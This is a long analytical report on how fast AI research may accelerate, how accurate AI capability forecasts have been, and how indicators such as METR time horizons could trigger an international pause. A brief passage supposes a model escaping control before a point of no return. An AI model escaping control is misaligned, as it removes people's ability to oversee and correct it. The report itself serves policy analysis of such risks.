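Public evidence on algorithms was closer to the October report. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, unlike in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Its authors found this puzzling because in January one research team had used a simple model and very little computing to improve on the best known results in all five optimisation problems it tried. Companies say they have found more efficiencies internally. If they keep these secret, the public record would miss much of the speed-up.

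In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For comparison, American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

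Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap could slow takeoff itself. A program can test whether code runs, but it's harder to check whether a research direction is worth six months and 10,000 chips. If AI improves much faster at coding than at choosing research directions, a company could reach the Automated Coder quickly and then wait years for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

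Their argument about organisations works best for harms that require people to adopt AI, such as mass unemployment. An AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would struggle to compete with or control. Kapoor and his co-authors would put more effort into institutional reform and society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better defences would limit what an uncontrolled system could do, but people would have to build them before such a system exists.

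### How much time each view leaves

For someone planning a pause, the fast and slow views are closer than they look. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, even though his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion at more than 50%.

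Under the nine-to-one rule from the worked example, governments should have a pause in effect by the time the cumulative chance of arrival reaches 10%. If the monthly chance is constant, that takes about twelve months on Erdil's figure and less than four on Kokotajlo's. The monthly chance probably rises over time, which would make both dates later. Even so, someone who doubts that full automation will come before 2040 could conclude that a pause is needed within a year or two.

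| View | Basis | Time it leaves for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Simulation of research feedback | 9 to 18 months from the Automated Coder at the median; 3.6 to 15.5 years at the 90th percentile |
| Davidson | Simple model of software feedback | About a year from November 2026, if software feedback is strong enough without more chips |
| Christiano | Judgement and a concrete scenario | About three months until the chance reaches 10%, if it is the same every month |
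| Erdil | Judgement | About twelve months until the chance reaches 10%, on the same assumption |
| Google's October report | The company's own research record | No estimate; takeoff may not have begun |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Speed of organisational change | Probably years for harms that depend on adoption; no estimate for others |

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between these views. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A pause has to come before that point, which could be earlier than top-expert-dominating AI if a model escapes or a rival steals it, or later if people keep control of very capable systems for a while.

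### What would tell the views apart

Suppose two people watch a company from the day it reaches the Automated Coder. One expects the feedback in Gan's 18-month path. The other expects progress to start at the same speed but thinks only additional chips will speed it up. The first expects AI to have covered 10% of the scale after six months, and the second expects 9%. Top-expert-dominating AI would then be 12 months away if the first is right and 24 months away if the second is. They expect 29% and 21% after a year, but by then only six months would remain if the first is right.

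The speed of progress would show whether there is feedback sooner than the level reached would. After six months, research would be going about 26% faster with feedback than without it, and after a year, twice as fast. But METR estimates Anthropic's current pace at 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, a range far too wide to reveal a 26% difference.

A better test would be to measure how much capability a company gains while its computing power for experiments stays constant. If the gains kept accelerating, that would be evidence that Davidson's condition holds, while a slowdown would suggest that chips are the main limit. It would also help to measure the time between doublings of software efficiency, which should shrink if *r* is above 1 and lengthen if it is below.

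Google's figure for human involvement could also become informative. If the share of code changes that need a person fell from 88% to 20% and the laboratory's capability index kept rising at its old rate, coding would not be the bottleneck. If the index rose faster without a matching increase in computing power, Google's October finding would no longer support a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, although the company redacted some of the evidence.

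To test for the chasm that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe, evaluators could have AI and experts choose research directions and see whose choices worked better. Each round would take longer than marking code, perhaps months. Slow adoption in ordinary businesses would support the three authors' main argument, but it would be weak evidence about AI companies' own laboratories, where the effects of a fast takeoff would appear first.

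## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Forecasters have predicted a year ahead, to within a few months, when AI systems would reach some benchmark scores. Their forecasts of bigger achievements have been off by years or even decades, nearly always because they expected them too late. Nobody can yet score forecasts of the milestones that matter most for a pause, because AI systems have not reached any of those milestones.

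### Benchmark scores a year ahead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people, who forecast several benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results. The last column below converts each miss into time, assuming that scores rose in a straight line during the year and revenue grew at a steady rate. "Early" means that AI reached the forecast level before the end of 2025.

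| What people forecast | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Rough error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Under a month early |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Under a month early |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 months early |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 months early |
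| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 months late |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 5 months early |

These forecasts are good for a field that changes so fast. Many respondents underestimated revenue because they assumed it would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of when people answered. The first respondents answered when the best score was 2%. Within a few weeks, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 24%, which already exceeded the early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, a year away, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* recounts. People who answered after the announcement guessed about ten points too high, which roughly cancelled out the early respondents' low guesses.

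Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell inside 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The average over seven questions was 77%, so on the whole respondents were well calibrated (their ranges contained the true value about as often as they expected).

Respondents did worse on a question more relevant to a pause. At the time, OpenAI rated the danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many respondents had doubted that a chatbot could give a beginner much help.

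### A panel that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, which then had 339 experts. The institute also questions superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and members of the public.

The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, reviews his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025, at least a year ahead of his forecast, and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead. Most of the panel had been less optimistic than Todd; only 23% of its experts expected AI to have more or less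 exhausted the benchmark by the end of 2030.

AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast eight months after they did, and for a date a year later than theirs, but predicted only 32%. His forecast was much less accurate even though he had more information. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd says he often forecast about halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also thinks he misread low scores, because going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

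He made the same kind of mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. He forecast that AI would score 23% at the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. For his other three formal forecasts, the figures fell within his ranges. One of the three was for frontier companies' combined revenue, and he now thinks his median of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

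A newer LEAP forecast went out of date while the panel was still answering. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that AI would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At the growth rate implied by the experts' forecast, AI would have reached that level in early December, about seven months later. Todd dates the result to April, so the model may have existed before METR published the result.

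Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, did better with her own list of predictions. In January 2026 she published five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In August she judged there that AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. It had arguably managed one of the harder tasks, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, but was far from being able to organise a wedding. Her probabilities imply about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of the year, so she seems well calibrated. She judged that milestones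 were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, which means that one she expected in ten months would arrive about two or three months early.

Company leaders, by contrast, predicted advances too early. Todd suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

### Mathematical breakthroughs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best source on forecasts made three years ahead. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of those questions had resolved, including four about what AI could do.

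| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert expected the gold medal in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. They were about five and ten years too late.

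The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't cautious about all new technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over the 38 questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that just extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend. This matches Todd's experience that forecasters lost accuracy when they departed from a trend because its next few points looked implausible.

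Professional AI researchers made the largest error. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize from an American institute. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. The median forecast, made 21 months earlier, was about 27 years too late.

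LEAP's panellists were closer. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in about 2037, still more than ten years late. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

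A few people did predict this. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who made a prediction about AI and mathematics in July 2025 that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But someone is always more optimistic than the rest, so one correct prediction doesn't show whether a government should have believed Schmidt beforehand.

Good forecasts of FrontierMath wouldn't have prevented these errors either. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Forecasters have to guess what score a breakthrough requires before they can turn a benchmark forecast into a date for it, and they have guessed badly. They would also have to guess what score the Automated Coder requires.

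### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, was faster than its members' median forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members expected it later. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

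*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put reality roughly three months behind the scenario after the nine months to the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, which would put reality two to five months behind after sixteen months.

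If a forecast overestimates the pace of AI progress by a constant proportion, the error in its predicted dates grows the further ahead it looks. At 75% of the predicted pace, a capability expected in 3 months arrives one month late, one expected in 12 months arrives four months late, and one expected in 36 months arrives a year late.

Accuracy varied widely between metrics, which the single figure does not show. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the story predicted. The story also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, only a few months after publication. The best model scored 74.5% that summer, and scores were still below 85% at the end of the year.

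The grade also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February figure rises from 65% to 75% if they average individual predictions instead of categories. METR's time horizon was growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only two-thirds as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error. By August they had also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which could explain part of the improvement.

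The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's contribution to software research, the measure most relevant to a takeoff, had reached only 17% of the predicted value. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue, which measures real-world usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

Then in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that if METR's new estimate for Anthropic was right, AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The measures aren't quite the same, but in nine months their view of AI's effect on research had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. A government using the scenario's pace as a guide would have received two opposite assessments within a year.

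Some of the scenario's political predictions haven't come true. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of that. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026, which was right about chatbots, agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Nardo expects forecasts to get worse as politics and economics matter more to what happens with AI. People planning a pause need political forecasts as well as technical ones, since the decision lag is mostly political.

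### How far the dates have moved in 2026

A government preparing a treaty needs a forecast that stays roughly stable during negotiations. The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts, so anyone can see how much its dates have changed. The table shows its median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
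| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in the first three months of 2026 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that they now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, because METR had changed its test and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also used his own judgement to lower the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's latest model had impressed him.

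In August, Kokotajlo estimated the date with three separate methods, based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up programmers get from AI. The results were almost the same, which made him slightly more confident. But he had picked the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. Three months later, they all thought the dates had been too late.

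The group inferred from METR's November report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November. The model could still be sound, but this result should lower confidence in it. Someone who had been 80% sure of the model, and who thought a speed-up this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong, should now be only about 35% sure of it.

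In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland gave only a 10% chance that the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, would arrive by June 2027. By 10 November, all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A government that began 18 months of treaty talks in August, relying on Kokotajlo's median, would have expected the talks to end ten months before the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived. By November, it would have expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive before the talks ended.

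Other forecasters have moved in the same directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, after a year without the unusually fast progress its author had thought possible. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that in November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but they tend to see the same evidence at the same time, so several simultaneous revisions aren't much more convincing than one.

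Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are now changing their views too quickly. He largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but he objects that they concern AI's effect on AI research and don't show whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every other field. Progress in those fields could depend on collecting data from outside the laboratory. He also thinks more computing power for experiments could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI would be contributing less than the forecasters assume.

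His first point barely weakens a forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone that Scher and colleagues want a pause to come before. It weakens the forecast of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 much more. His second point applies to both forecasts.

### Why one panel says 2050

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. At about the same time, the AI Futures Project's forecasts implied top-expert-dominating AI around the end of 2030. That date comes from combining Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder with the takeoff times they then favoured. The two groups' milestones have different definitions.

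LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This requires less skill than top-expert-dominating AI, which has to beat the best experts. But LEAP's AGI also has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. LEAP dates its arrival to the year when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. A company could have a top-expert-dominating AI in its laboratory years before the AI met those conditions.

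The groups also make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out regulation and deliberate slowdowns. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, the LEAP panellists gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% lowers those chances to 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The same calculation gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

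Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for when all occupations would be fully automatable. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, yet the dates were 69 years apart. In a survey of 738 researchers a year before, the medians for the same two questions were 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years closer in one year.

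Definitions probably explain only part of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project, though, because the two groups also disagree about a quantity they define in the same way. LEAP's experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in about 2030, roughly 50 months after the survey. If the horizon doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, it would get there in about ten months, so the experts expected this progress to take five times as long. If they expected the whole path to AGI to take five times as long as the AI Futures Project did, they would put AGI at about 2050, which is their actual forecast. The superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, which is a little under three times as long as it would take at Kokotajlo's rate. The same ratio would put AGI at about 2039, leaving definitions and later obstacles to explain eight of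 the seventeen years between the superforecasters' forecast and the AI Futures Project's.

The calculation is rough and assumes that the ratio stays constant. But it suggests that a government couldn't reconcile the two forecasts just by rewriting the question. The experts and the AI Futures Project disagree most about the speed of progress, and results so far on speed are closer to the project's expectations.

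LEAP's answers have at least been stable. In 2025, and again nine months later in 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between the two surveys, AI beat the panel's expectations on several benchmarks. The stability could mean that the original answers were right, or that the panelists hadn't taken the new results into account.

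### Weaknesses in the record

Scoring date forecasts early mostly finds the ones that were too late. If a breakthrough predicted for 2054 happens within two years, the forecast was clearly too late, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2054. The mathematical breakthroughs have this problem, as does any other list of surprises. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, and four years later only 69 had a clear answer. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid this bias because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. The AI Digest survey used such questions, so it is better evidence than its modest subject matter suggests.

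The choice of questions also matters. Cotra notes that she picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. Half of AI Digest's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and companies work hard to raise their scores on those. A forecast of how soon AI will run a research department well would be harder to make and score.

The samples are also smaller than they look. AI Digest had 421 respondents but only about a dozen outcomes, all from one year in which AI advanced quickly. The 2022 tournament's four AI results shared one main cause, which was that language models improved faster than most people expected. Todd made five formal forecasts, and three of the outcomes fell within his ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer of five outcomes within range about a quarter of the time.

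A government would need about 25 independent outcomes to tell whether a forecaster's 10th percentile is really a 30th percentile. With that many, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the error and about a 3% chance of wrongly faulting a well-calibrated forecaster. There are no outcomes yet for the Automated Coder or the milestones after it. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that experts on AGI in general have no track record to check.

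Forecasters who do well on easier questions might not do well on harder ones. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Governments therefore can't settle the disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive by relying on whoever forecast best last year.

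Relying on a single expert's range would also be a mistake. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts contributes about as much to the total variation as each expert's own uncertainty. If the two contribute equally, a range that covers both is about 40% wider than a typical expert's.

Forecasts in other fields give some grounds for optimism. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective probabilities generally matched what happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems may soon be able to supply many more forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, according to de Neufville's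 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that nobody knows how well this success carries over to unusual questions, including conditional ones such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A government considering a pause needs a conditional forecast, because it wants to know when a milestone would arrive without a pause.

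### The precision shown so far

The table sorts forecasts by how soon the event followed, since a government can only act on the forecast it has before the event.

| Forecast | Months until it happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026: time horizon of about three hours | Under 1 | 7 months early |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath | 4 at most | At least 12 months early |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: OpenAI worth $500 billion | 6 | 4 months late |
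| AI Digest medians, 2025: five benchmarks and revenue | 7 to 21 | From 5 months early to 9 months late |
| Todd, 2025: 94% on FrontierMath | 13 | At least 36 months early |
| AI researchers, 2024: a famous open problem in mathematics | 21 | About 330 months early |
| 2022 tournament, experts: Olympiad gold medal | About 36 | About 60 months early |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters: Olympiad gold medal | About 36 | About 120 months early |

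Someone who follows a steady trend should be able to predict, three months ahead, when a benchmark score will be reached to within a month or two. This is an inference from the pace of *AI 2027*, and the actual short-range forecasts in the table were less accurate. A single new model can deliver a year's expected progress at once, as o3 did. The AI Futures Project also saw a speed-up within three months that it had thought less than 4% likely.

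For forecasts made twelve months ahead, the AI Digest errors span 14 months from the earliest to the latest. Six results are too few to estimate the 10th and 90th percentiles reliably, and the true range is probably somewhat wider. These forecasters were unusually willing to expect fast progress, which has made their forecasts more accurate since 2024. For a broader panel like LEAP, the errors run to several years.

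Nobody has shown that they can predict a particular achievement 36 months ahead with useful precision. The best informed group in the 2022 tournament was off by five years. A forecaster whose only error was *AI 2027*'s error in speed would be 12 to 19 months late, but that scenario is only 20 months old, so it hasn't yet been tested over 36 months.

These figures are for scores and achievements that people can recognise when they happen. The 18-month treaty in the worked example needed a forecast no more than 12 months wide when the median was two years away, so even the 14-month width is too wide. Nobody has demonstrated precise forecasts of the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher or top-expert-dominating AI at any lead time, and the forecasters who follow these milestones most closely moved their dates by about a year between August and November.

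## How early-warning indicators have performed

Governments that can't rely on a forecast could instead pause when an early-warning indicator reaches a set level. This works only if the indicator changes well before the danger arrives, people can measure it precisely and quickly, and a rival can check the result. By the spring of 2026, the strongest AI models had become too capable for the best-known indicator, METR's time horizon, to measure well. That summer, Anthropic may have passed an early-warning threshold almost four months before it said so.

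### How METR estimates a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR tests AI on 228 software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a small AI model. METR times several engineers on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. An AI then tries each task several times without help, and a program marks its answers.

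METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α at 6 and β at 0.6, it is 2¹⁰ minutes, or about 17 hours. The same AI's 80% time horizon is 3.4 hours.

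Those made-up values give results close to METR's for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026. METR put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If time horizons double every 105 days, the two ends are about nine months of progress apart.

Suppose a treaty had set its trigger at a time horizon of 16 hours. The trigger would have gone off three months early if the model's true time horizon was 8.5 hours, and six months late if it was 55 hours. Assuming the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the timing error would be about six months apart. That range is narrower than any of the last section's forecasts of the Automated Coder, but it covers only uncertainty about where AI is now. A forecast of when AI will reach a higher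 level also has to include uncertainty about future growth.

METR gave 16 hours as a minimum time horizon for the last model on its chart because its test set contains few tasks that long. The chart ends in May 2026. By October, the strongest models had gone unmeasured for five months. At the earlier growth rate, time horizons would have almost tripled in that time.

### Problems with the scale

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs without this assumption. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily again. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, though METR's chart shows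 both as a tenfold gain. Their version was also better than METR's at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to.

The critique casts more doubt on earlier readings than on recent ones. Models seemed to improve faster than they really did as they passed through the flat stretch, but today's time horizons are in hours, where the scale doesn't have this problem. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Still, nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks that take people weeks. If there is, a trigger set there could go off after a small improvement.

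METR has also changed the test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones in Time Horizon 1.1. METR had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After the update, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

Part of that change came from the new test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured with both versions. A doubling on the old test corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that ratio, a seven-month doubling time becomes 5.8 months, and a trigger five doublings away is expected in 29 months instead of 35, even though the AI systems are the same. With only seven systems, the interval around the 1.2 runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the trigger could have moved by anywhere from less than a month to almost ten months. Costa estimates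 that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31 systems.

An agreement would therefore have to specify the test version and how to convert the trigger when the test changes. Converting it would require running the same models on both versions before retiring the old one.

Costa's audit covered 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both a METR time horizon and a public estimate of their training computation. This is a problem for a treaty like MIRI's, which caps training computation as a proxy for capability. Of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers keep the weights private), 19 had no computation estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR time horizon.

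METR was also the source of 73% of the quantitative results in Costa's records. It publishes enough data for outsiders like Nguyen and Fithian to redo its analysis, but if its tasks happen to suit AI unusually well or badly, there is little independent evidence to reveal the error. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the percentages don't describe the whole field.

### The capabilities index

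A capabilities index does not depend on a single set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the result is harder to interpret than a length of time, because nobody knows what an extra ten points will let a model do.

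Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it hasn't released. Scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, a lead of roughly five months. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the old trend. A trigger based on the latest model would have gone off with Mythos Preview and then apparently reset with Opus 4.7.

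It is also hard to tell what kind of acceleration the scores show. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several shapes to the same data, including a straight line, a line with one bend and curves that keep steepening. A bend means that progress sped up once, while a steepening curve means that it will keep speeding up, which is the case in which a pause would be most urgent. The two look similar shortly after the change, so a government that waits until it can distinguish them loses some of its warning time.

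### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the version in force since July. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

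Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. METR had reviewed the automated-research part of the February report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR also asked for evidence that would give an earlier signal.

That report came out on 14 August and covered February to July. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private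 figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's staff had started work at Anthropic two days before the report appeared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

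By one estimate, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

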